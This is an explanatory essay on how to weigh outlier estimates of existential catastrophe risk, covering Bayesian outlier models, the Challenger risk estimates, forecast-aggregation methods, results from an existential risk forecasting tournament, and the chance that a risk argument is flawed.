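The third premise is the weakest. For someone who starts at 3%, evidence that doubles the odds of a catastrophe raises the estimate only to 5.8%, which nobody would call an outlier. Others may privately hold an alarming estimate but report a moderate one to account for other people's opinions, as Hinton did in 2024. Even if every informed person were an outlier, most outliers could still be uninformed. The argument shows that trimming may discard valuable information, but how much this matters depends on how likely the dissenter is to be right.

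### What a small chance of being right is worth

Let q be the credence that the dissenter is right and the others are wrong, d the dissenter's estimate and m the others' estimate. The combined credence is

q × d + (1 − q) × m

The table applies this to a group at 3%, first with a dissenter at 95% and then with one at 0.000001%.

| q | Dissenter at 95% | Dissenter at 0.000001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.97% |
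| 5% | 7.6% | 2.85% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 2.4% |

The seismic committee's community weights use the same arithmetic, but q is the probability that a view is correct, not the share of experts who hold it. If one expert in a hundred holds a view, it could have a 20% chance of being correct, or almost none.

With q at 5%, the pessimist raises the combined figure by 4.6 percentage points and the optimist lowers it by 0.15, about a thirtieth as much. The difference arises because a group at 3% has 97 points of room above it and only three below. It can't come from the pessimist having better evidence, since both calculations give the dissenter the same chance of being right. If the group were at 97% instead, an optimist at 5% with the same q would lower the figure to 92.4%, while a pessimist at 99.999999% would raise it only to 97.15%.

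The asymmetry is appropriate for anyone calculating expected losses, and enormous stakes magnify it. But it also means that taking both dissenters equally seriously raises the average. If each is given a 5% chance of being right, the combined figure rises from 3% to 7.5%.

If q is at least 9.8%, the pessimist's view changes the decision on the policy that was worth its cost above a 12% risk. If a cheaper policy were worth its cost above a 1% risk, the optimist's view would lead us to reject it only if q were at least 67%.

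The formula can easily count a dissenter twice. Suppose the others would say 1% on their own reasoning but had already raised this to 3% because they took the dissenter somewhat seriously. A reader who gives the dissenter a 5% chance of being right should then combine the dissenter's 95% with the others' original 1%, which gives 5.7% instead of 7.6%. The formula also leaves out the chance that the dissenter has found a real danger but exaggerated it. If the true risk in that case were 30%, a q of 5% and the others' 3% would give only 4.4%.

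### Estimating q

Calculating q with Bayes' theorem requires three other numbers. The first is the probability, before anyone dissented, that the field had missed a serious danger. Suppose this is 2%, and that the risk of catastrophe is 95% if the field has missed one and 3% if it hasn't. Someone who believes this should put the overall risk at 4.8%, even if no expert has ever estimated it at 95%.

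The second number, f, is the share of experts who would notice the danger if it existed. The third, e, is the rate at which the other experts say 95% by mistake. If the danger exists, a randomly chosen expert says 95% with probability f + (1 − f)e. If it doesn't, the probability is e. Hearing an expert say 95% therefore multiplies the odds that the field has missed something by

[f + (1 − f)e] / e

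If a fifth of experts would notice the danger and 1% of the others make the mistake, the multiplier is 20.8. This raises the odds from 1:49 to 20.8:49, so q is about 30%.

| Would notice a real danger (f) | Say 95% by mistake (e) | q | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| 2% | 1% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.4% | 5.2% |

The result depends mostly on how f compares with e. In the last row, mistakes are five times as common as insight, and hearing the dissenter raises the estimated risk only from 4.8% to 5.2%. Nearly all of the increase above 3% comes from the suspicion that the field had missed something, which would be just as reasonable without the dissenter.

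These figures assume that only one expert has been heard. If others have also answered and didn't say 95%, each of their answers multiplies the odds by 1 − f. When a fifth of experts would notice the danger, a single dissenter on a panel of seven has a q of 10% instead of 30%. On a panel of 30, q falls below 0.1%, because about six members would be expected to notice a real danger. When only 2% would notice, the other 29 members' answers lower q only from 5.7% to 3.3%.

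A lone dissenter is credible only if the danger is hard to see, since otherwise other people would have seen it, and if people make extreme mistakes even more rarely than they spot such a danger. An extreme estimate is much better supported when several people reach it independently, but people who learned it from the first dissenter don't count.

Shared blind spots among the other 29 strengthen the dissenter's case. If they all learned to think about the problem in the same way, their answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to 29. In the extreme case, their answers together multiply the odds by 0.8 only once, which leaves q at about 25%.

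The error rate is also lower for someone who has given reasons that others can check, and higher for someone who gives alarming figures about everything. Researchers have used questions with known outcomes to test whether people's answers can reveal an informed minority, but applying the results to existential risk means assuming that the same signs of insight work there.

### Bayesian outlier theory

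Statisticians have studied the same problem with ordinary data, where a reading may be far from what earlier knowledge suggested and either one may be wrong. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian robustness modeling using regularly varying distributions*, credit Dawid's work from 1973 and O'Hagan's from 1979 onward with finding conditions under which a Bayesian calculation rejects one source and keeps the other.

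The calculation uses the analyst's prior for the true value and an error distribution, which describes how far readings tend to fall from the true value. The result depends on how heavy the tails of these two distributions are, meaning how common very large deviations are. For example, a bell curve puts about one value in 16,000 more than four standard deviations from its centre. The Cauchy distribution has a similar hump in the middle but much heavier tails, and with a scale of one unit it puts about one value in six more than four units from its centre.

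Suppose the analyst expects a value of zero and gets a reading two, four or ten units away. The table shows how far the analyst's average estimate of the true value should move toward the reading. The bell curves have a standard deviation of one unit, and the heavy-tailed distributions are Cauchy with a scale of one unit.

| Distance of the reading | Two bell curves | Heavy-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed prior |
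|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 9.8 |

If a reading is ten units from what the analyst expected, the error, the true value or both must be surprising. When both follow bell curves, two surprises of five units are far more likely than one of ten, so the analyst's new estimate is halfway between the expected value and the reading. When only the errors are heavy-tailed, a single huge error is the more likely explanation, and the analyst almost ignores the reading. When only the prior is heavy-tailed, the more likely explanation is that the true value is far from what the analyst expected, and the analyst almost accepts the reading.

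The correction for noise that gave 43%, by halving the distance between the pessimist's 95% and the group's 3%, assumes two bell curves. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review 50 years of this research and find such compromises unrealistic when the result conflicts with both sources, which is a fair description of 43%. They report that heavy-tailed models usually favour one source and wholly or partly reject the other as the conflict grows. With heavy-tailed errors, a dissenter who moves further away can therefore have less influence, as the middle column of the table shows.

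If the prior and the errors have equally heavy tails, one large surprise is still the best explanation, but the calculation doesn't determine whether the original expectation or the dissenter's reading is wrong. The analyst's belief then has two peaks, one near the original expectation and one near the reading. This is close to the mixture formula, with q as the share of belief in the peak near the reading.

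For existential risk, there are reasons to think that the distribution of errors in estimates and the distribution of the true risk both have heavy tails. Changing the wording of a question moved the public's median answer by a factor of around a million, so enormous errors are evidently possible. But many kinds of disaster roughly follow power laws, which have heavy tails, so the true risk could also be far above what most people expect. Deciding which tail is heavier amounts to deciding whether an extreme estimate is more likely to be noise or signal. Past data could settle this only if they included many extreme estimates whose accuracy later became known, and there are none for human extinction.

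A large group doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) describes the usual test of a model's robustness, which is to move the outliers ever further from the bulk of the data and see how the conclusion changes. Ignoring the outliers makes sense if the bulk consists of independent readings, but less sense if most of those readings share one source of error.

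Gagnon (2021) studies heavy-tailed priors as a way to reduce the influence of prior information, such as an expert's opinion, when it conflicts with the data collected. This lets the data outweigh the expert's opinion, but a dispute that consists almost entirely of opinions has too little data for that.

### The shuttle engineers

Dissent about the risk of a disaster is easier to judge when similar disasters have happened before. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected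 to lose only one.

Feynman examined the reasons behind the figures. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, whereas the shuttle did, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

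The managers also took warning signs as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals between the booster sections on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In tests a seal failed only when cut to a full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers hadn't meant the seals to erode at all. Nobody fully understood why the damage varied between flights, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

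The accident was strong evidence for the engineers' estimate. The chance of losing a shuttle within the first 25 flights was 22% if the risk was 1 in 100 and 0.025% if it was 1 in 100,000, which favours the higher estimate by a factor of almost 900. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. A study for NASA soon after Challenger had put the risk at 1 in 78, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The same article gives NASA's estimate from before the accident as 1 in 10,000, which is less extreme than the one Feynman reported but still far too low.

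NASA's later analysis suggested that even the engineers had been too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression* explains that analysts used what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights to estimate the risk at earlier milestones. They put it at about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, up to and including Challenger's last, according to a news story on collectSPACE. If those figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss.

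This is a good example of high estimates that an organisation should have taken seriously, but they came from a group of engineers who knew the machine best and disagreed with their managers, rather than from a lone dissenter. Whether the engineers looked like outliers depended on whose opinions counted. A simple average of the two groups' estimates would have put the risk at about 1 in 200, close enough to the engineers' figure to take the danger seriously. The geometric mean of odds would have put it at about 1 in 3,200.

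An independent engineer who consulted for NASA is a better candidate for a lone dissenter. In Feynman's figures for the main engines, he put the risk of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, while engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000 and managers again said 1 in 100,000. No engine failure ever destroyed a shuttle. If the risk of that had been 1 to 2 in 100 on every flight, the chance of such a record would have been 7% to 26%. NASA kept improving the engines, so the record doesn't show whether the consultant was right. Few people who retell the Challenger story mention him.

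### The dissenters nobody remembers

NASA had commissioned a much more pessimistic estimate two decades earlier. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that General Electric calculated a less than 5% chance of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely. Astronauts later landed on six of the seven missions that attempted it, and all of them returned. If the 5% applied to each attempt, the chance of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million.

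Taking a badly wrong dissenter seriously can also make people less willing to listen to the next one. According to the same article, the experience with the forgotten estimate strengthened NASA's preference for relying on good design instead of numerical risk analysis. That preference left the agency with less to check its managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 against.

Stories about vindicated dissenters are therefore a poor guide to q. Suppose 100 dissenters give extreme warnings and five are right. If people remember 80% of the correct warnings and 2% of the others, they will remember four correct warnings and about two mistaken ones. About two-thirds of the dissenters they remember will have been right, compared with one in 20 of all dissenters.

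Some warnings may look mistaken only because people listened and prevented the disaster. Counting these as failures makes dissenters look less accurate than they are. A fair test would need a complete list of warnings, recorded in advance, and what people did in response. Forecasting tournaments provide something closer to such a list, but on questions where a wrong answer does little harm.

### Deferring to the majority

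If we can't estimate q from history, perhaps we can get it from a general principle about disagreement. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are about equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence. On the Equal Weight View, which Adam Elga defended in 2007, people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. If 30 peers estimate 3% and one estimates 95%, the simple average is about 6%. The dissenter should then move almost all the way to the majority, and the others should each move up three points.

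If every dissenter did this before publishing an estimate, lists of estimates would contain no outliers, and readers would lose whatever the dissenters knew. That is a reason for dissenters to publish their independent impressions, but not a reason to act on them.

The main philosophical alternative is that other people's opinions matter because of the evidence behind them. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) defends a version of this view and uses an example with marbles to show that no single way of averaging opinions can be right. An urn contains equal numbers of black and white marbles, and a dealer secretly marks one. If an expert sees a jar of ten marbles that includes the marked one, and seven of the ten are white, the expert should say there is a 70% chance that the marked marble is white.

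Suppose a second expert also says 70%. If the dealer refilled the jar with nine new marbles around the marked one, the two reports are separate evidence, and a listener should go to about 84%. If both experts saw the same marbles, the second report adds nothing, so the listener should stay at 70%. If only some of the marbles were the same, the listener should settle between those figures, depending on how many the two jars shared. The number of people who agree is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence they have. Thirty experts who have read the same papers and think about them the same way may deserve little more deference than one.

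Another of Weatherson's examples gives some support to outliers. One expert sees a jar of 20 marbles, one of which is marked. The dealer then removes ten unmarked marbles and shows the rest to the other expert, who therefore knows more about which marble could be the marked one. The first expert rounds to the nearest 10%, so the listener can't tell who saw which jar. If the experts say 40% and 80%, the listener should say 80%, and if they say 50% and 90%, the listener should say 90%.

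The listener should usually side with the expert whose estimate is further from the starting point of 50%. Lopsided mixtures are more common in small jars than in large ones, so the more extreme report probably came from the better-informed expert. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein calls this rule Thrasymachus' Principle. Weatherson's explanation is that a rational expert takes a strong view only when they have strong evidence, while someone with a weaker view probably hasn't seen that evidence.

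The principle is harder to apply to p(doom). Weatherson's experts make only rounding errors, so e is essentially zero and the main argument against outliers doesn't arise. The principle also needs an agreed starting point. If everyone started at 0.1%, the pessimist at 95% has moved much further than a group at 3%. If they started at 50%, the group has moved slightly further than the pessimist, and someone at 0.000001% has moved further than either. The principle could therefore favour the pessimist, the majority or the optimist.

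Weatherson also leaves open what to do when the experts know one another's opinions and still disagree. In models like his, such experts would have to agree, by a result that Robert Aumann published in 1976. Since the XPT's forecasters didn't, at least some of them must have started from different assumptions or doubted one another's reasoning. A listener therefore can't judge how much evidence they have by the strength of their views.

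## What forecasting evidence shows about dissenters

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether the people who disagreed with everyone else were informed or mistaken. They have developed two ways to find an informed minority without knowing anyone's track record. One uses people's predictions of each other's answers, and the other uses only the forecasts.

### The surprisingly popular answer

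Most people who are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because they know it as a large and historic city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg. The minority who say no probably know this, but a majority vote ignores what they know. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a remedy that adds one question:

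1. Ask each person to answer yes or no.
2. Ask each person what percentage of people will say yes.
3. Average these predictions.
4. Choose the answer that got more votes than people predicted.

People who think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania expect almost everyone to agree, while people who know it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered because they can guess the mistake others will make. Both groups therefore predict a large yes vote when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital. The actual yes vote is smaller than predicted, which makes no the "surprisingly popular" answer.

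Giving more weight to confident people doesn't solve the problem. In the survey, the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also proved that votes and confidence can't always identify the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. The table shows their example, which compares idealised versions of two questions.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
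|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote on 490 items covering US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

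The art results are the most relevant to rare dangers. Expensive works are uncommon, so people who don't recognise a work tend to guess that it is cheap. That is sensible for one person, but a vote counts the same assumption once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. Experts who all start by assuming that catastrophes are rare could make the same mistake as a group.

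Prelec and colleagues say that the rule also works for questions nobody can verify, so someone could use it to ask whether current evidence puts the risk of extinction above 50%. But the theory assumes a large crowd whose members know how people would vote if the answer were yes and if it were no. The rule could go badly wrong with a lone dissenter on a small panel.

In the previous section's example, there is a 2% chance of a missed danger that a fifth of experts would notice, and a 1% rate of mistaken alarms. If 30 experts knew these figures and reasoned perfectly from them, they would predict on average that less than 2% of the panel would raise the alarm. One person in 30 is 3.3%, so a single dissenter would make the alarming answer surprisingly popular. Even with no danger, at least one expert would raise a mistaken alarm on 26% of such panels. Since real dangers are rare, about 13 in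 14 of the rule's alarms would be false.

### Finding a minority from the skew

The second method uses the direction of the skew in the forecasts to tell which way a minority disagrees, so it needs no extra question (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2024, *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*). For example, if most forecasters say about 20% and a few say 90%, the few high forecasts stretch the upper tail of the distribution, which is called a positive skew.

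Let μ be the mean of the forecasts and σ their standard deviation. The skew is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by σ³. Some skew is normal when the mean is low, because forecasts have more room above the mean than below it. The method therefore subtracts the skew of a standard bell-like curve for probabilities, the beta distribution, with the same mean and standard deviation:

excess skew = skew − 2σ(1 − 2μ) / (μ(1 − μ) + σ²)

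The pooled forecast is then

log-odds of the pooled forecast = a + b × (log-odds of μ) + c × ∛(excess skew)

The logarithms are natural. The constant a corrects for forecasters who are usually too high or too low, b extremises the mean, and c sets how far the pooled forecast moves toward the minority. Researchers estimate all three from past questions, so c tests whether dissenting minorities have been informed. It is positive if they have tended to be right and negative if they have tended to be wrong.

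Powell and colleagues estimated the constants on two sets of data. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, supplied 462 geopolitical questions with about 500 forecasters each. The other set had 500 general-knowledge statements, and about 100 people judged how likely each was to be true. The constant c was 3.1 for the geopolitical questions and 1.7 for the statements, both clearly above zero.

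Suppose 90 forecasters say 20% and 10 say 90%, for a mean of 27%. When fitted to the geopolitical questions without a skew term, the formula gives 2%, because it treats the low mean as a sign that the event won't happen. The full formula, which includes the skew term, gives 23%.

The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better. For "middle fifth", the researchers removed the highest 40% and the lowest 40% of forecasts. For "densest cluster", they kept only the forecasts in the narrowest interval containing half of them, or a quarter for the general-knowledge statements.

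| Method | Geopolitical questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Mean of the middle fifth | 0.084 | 0.171 |
| Mean of the densest cluster | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| Extremised mean | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Mean of the five forecasters with the best records | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| Skew-adjusted extremised mean | 0.046 | 0.098 |

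Adding the skew term lowered the extremised mean's score by a quarter on the geopolitical questions and by about 8% on the general-knowledge statements. It also changed which outcome the pooled forecast favoured on some items. On the geopolitical questions, 20 of these changes were corrections and eight were new mistakes. On the statements, 17 were corrections and 11 were new mistakes.

These results are good evidence that dissenting minorities often have useful information, at least on questions of this kind. Powell and colleagues suspect that this information comes in lumps, such as a decisive fact that only a few people have found. The skew made one of the biggest differences on the question of whether Viktor Yanukovych would leave Ukraine's presidency before 10 May 2014, and a few forecasters may have followed the news more closely. Powell and colleagues caution that the data show only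 an association between skew and outcomes, which may have some other cause.

Disagreement about existential risk from AI is less likely to depend on a fact most people haven't heard. The method also needs at least about 30 past questions and 30 forecasts per question to improve on the extremised mean. It can find a minority of 50 people among 500, but it is of little use for assessing one person on a panel of seven.

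### Whether trimming improves accuracy

In the same table, trimming the highest and lowest 40% of forecasts improved the score by 14% on the geopolitical questions and not at all on the general knowledge questions. Keeping only the densest cluster of forecasts improved it by about a quarter on both. Powell and colleagues chose how much to trim by checking which amounts worked well on the same data, so these gains may be slightly overstated.

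Trimming probably helped mainly because the plain mean was too close to 50%. The mean was on the correct side of 50% for 91% of the geopolitical questions and about 75% of the statements. Dropping dissenters moves the average toward the majority view, which usually moves it away from 50%, and the majority was usually right on these questions. But extremising the mean moves it away from 50% directly, without dropping anyone, and this improved the score by more than a third on both sets. If dissenters had mostly contributed noise, trimming should have done better relative to methods that kept them.

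The more accurate methods also make more confident forecasts, so when they are wrong, they tend to be very wrong. The skew-adjusted mean's scores had a standard deviation of 0.159 across the geopolitical questions, compared with 0.095 for the plain mean. A good average score is less reassuring for existential catastrophe, where one very bad error could decide the outcome.

Recent evidence also weighs against averaging every forecast. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, studied a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes. The errors in the experts' single best guesses appeared to have very heavy tails, and his simulations showed that averages of such values may never converge, however many values they include. This problem can affect averages of log-odds, which are unbounded, but not averages of probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1.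 Cooke's result is therefore a better reason to use a median or trim when pooling log-odds than when pooling probabilities.

### Why the formulas don't transfer

Nobody has a set of resolved extinction questions that could show whether the skew-adjusted formula, the most accurate in the table, works for p(doom). Its constants were fitted to geopolitical questions, where events with an average forecast well below 50% usually didn't happen, so it pushes low averages much lower. Suppose 90 forecasters put the risk at 3% and ten put it at 95%. The mean is 12.2%, but the formula gives 0.05%, less than a fiftieth of the majority's estimate.

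Even the direction in which to adjust an average forecast is uncertain. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, point out that extremising the average away from 50% can move it the wrong way if the forecasters started from a different probability. If everyone started at 70% and their evidence lowered the average to 60%, the evidence supports a figure below 60%, but the usual correction raises the average. Peker and Wilkening instead estimate the group's starting point from what members predict about each other's forecasts, then push the average away from that point. This generally improved calibration in tests on general knowledge, sports and art prices.

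For a rare event, the choice of starting point can matter more than any outlier. Suppose a group started at 0.1%, and its evidence raised the average to 3%. Extremising away from 50% with a power of 1.5 lowers the estimate to 0.5%, as if the group had strong evidence of safety. If we use the same power but extremise away from 0.1%, the estimate rises to about 15%, because the group's evidence now counts as evidence of danger. People who disagree about p(doom) often disagree about the starting point too, so a method that assumes they share one may not help.

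### How the XPT's forecasters have done so far

The XPT provides more relevant evidence, because its participants gave both short-run forecasts and estimates of existential risk. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and described the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

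Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems achieved gold-level results in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
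| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. But all four depended on how quickly AI models improved, so the true factor may be closer to three, about what a single outcome provides.

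The experts did worse on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but only the AI experts were closer to the truth. Their success may therefore be partly due to a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field.

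Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended current trends. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. That supports pooling forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the median was more accurate than a mean that included the extremes.

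The Forecasting Research Institute then compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their estimates of existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. The most accurate participants were not consistently worried or relaxed, so these data do not support dismissing high estimates because good forecasters supposedly reject them, or claiming that good forecasters take the danger more seriously.

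The correlation may be missing partly because the questions couldn't separate the two sides. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's original announcement quotes a finding that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people expect the same things by 2025 but disagree about 2100, their accuracy in 2025 can't show who is right about 2100. The comparison also grouped participants into quarters by accuracy and gave the median risk estimate for each quarter, which wouldn't reveal one unusually accurate dissenter.

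Another commenter noticed that some of the most successful entrants in a 2023 forecasting competition, including the group Samotsvety, had higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that they might have noticed the pattern because they shared the view.

Superforecasters who underestimated AI progress also did not necessarily underestimate the risk of catastrophe. They could accept that AI is advancing much faster than expected and still think that people will keep control of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel judged a catastrophe by 2100 to be five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. If superforecasters applied the same factor to extinction, their median would rise from 0.38% to 1.9%, still below the AI experts' original 3%.

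More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. These questions will test forecasting skill over a longer range, but they won't directly test whether the forecasters are right about extinction.

### Predicting what other people will say

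The XPT's organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so they based bonuses partly on how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute calls this skill intersubjective accuracy, and the organisers are studying whether people who have it make more reliable long-run forecasts. Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

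In the idealised Philadelphia example, 67% of people vote yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg predict that 71% will vote yes, while those who vote yes predict 86%. The informed minority predicts the vote better because it understands both the truth and the popular mistake. If people with high p(doom) had that kind of insight, they should have predicted the other forecasts well. The example therefore suggests that their failure to do so should count against them.

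But the measure can also penalise dissenters for reasons unrelated to insight. Many people assume that others think more or less as they do. Suppose the typical estimate in a group is 1%. If a member at 1% and a member at 40% both make this assumption, the first will predict the others' estimates almost perfectly and the second will be 39 points off. The first will appear to understand the other forecasters better, even though neither has thought about them. If errors are measured in percentage points, a member at 0.0001% who makes the same assumption will be off by only about one point, so the measure mostly penalises dissenters with high estimates.

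Researchers who pool forecasts disagree about how to use forecasters' predictions of one another's answers. Peker and Wilkening describe one method that gives more weight to people who predict their peers well, which would probably lower a pooled estimate from the XPT. Another gives more weight to people whose own forecast differs from what they expect others to say. Under the second method, someone who said 40% and correctly predicted that the others would say 1% would get more weight than someone who said 1% and expected the others to agree.

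The XPT's data could help distinguish between these interpretations. Among participants with similarly high estimates, some presumably knew how unusual their estimates were and some didn't. If those who knew were also more accurate on the 38 resolved questions, predicting others' estimates well would be a sign of insight and not just of having typical opinions.

### What remains untested at low probabilities

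Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within a few years, and many concerned events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, explains that the organisers of the intelligence community's tournaments deliberately chose events that question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Philip Tetlock led the research that identified superforecasters, and he and his co-authors expect the benefits of their methods to shrink toward zero as events become rarer. They say nobody had tested whether superforecasting teams could handle extreme risks.

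On questions like those in the tournaments, superforecasters who wanted to catch 84% of the events that happened would also raise false alarms for 50% of those that didn't. To catch 99%, they would raise false alarms for 90%. These rough figures suggest that acting on every warning would mean responding to many false alarms, even if all the warnings came from skilled forecasters.

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) adds another difficulty, which concerns events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Forecasters learn their scores at once if such an event happens, but otherwise have to wait until the deadline. Impatient forecasters therefore care more about the score they would get if the event happened soon. For example, someone who believes the probability is 1%, but values a score at the deadline half as much as one today, does best by reporting about 2%. The incentive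 is reversed for human extinction. A forecaster who cared only about the score would report zero, because nobody would be alive to receive a score if extinction happened.

*Time preference effects in forecasting* also cites a 2017 finding that people who always predict calamity can seem more accurate than skilled forecasters when people check forecasts only after a disaster. This is another reason to distrust stories about vindicated dissenters.

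Direct research on small probabilities is still at an early stage. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute described the subject in 2023 as "very little studied", and the institute's 2025 account of the resolved questions listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work. A forum comment, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, proposes testing how well each forecaster handles small probabilities, then recalculating the XPT's results with poor performers given less weight or excluded. This could reduce the influence of some extreme estimates, but it would discount them because the forecasters did poorly on the test, not because the estimates were extreme.

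## Whether estimates near zero or near certainty can be justified

People who give estimates like one in five million or 99.999999% have arguments for them, but the chance that those arguments are wrong limits how extreme an estimate can sensibly be in either direction.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

When a safety report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's own reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

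P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. P(X|not A), the risk that remains if the argument fails, is usually the hardest term to estimate. Call it the fallback risk.

If the report's argument for a one-in-a-billion risk has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were, the possibility of a flaw contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the report's estimate. The total would still be about one in 100,000 if the report's estimate were one in a trillion.

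The formula also lowers very high estimates. If an argument puts the risk at 99% but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the fallback risk is 10%, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81%. Replacing 99% with Yampolskiy's 99.999999% gives 82%, so the six extra nines add less than one percentage point.

One in 1,000 is a fairly low estimate of the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though they know that a mistake could kill someone. Some mistakes would also survive any amount of checking. Lord Kelvin's calculation that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong mainly because nobody yet knew about radioactive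 heating.

Physicists have faced this problem with particle colliders. One analysis put the risk that a collider on Long Island would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. Reaching that figure took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw in the analysis, five years after the collider started running. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and estimates of the fallback risk have to allow for that.

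*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth below 10^−40. Even if his argument had only a one in a trillion chance of being flawed, and the risk of disaster given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the total risk would be 10^−24, which is ten million billion times higher.

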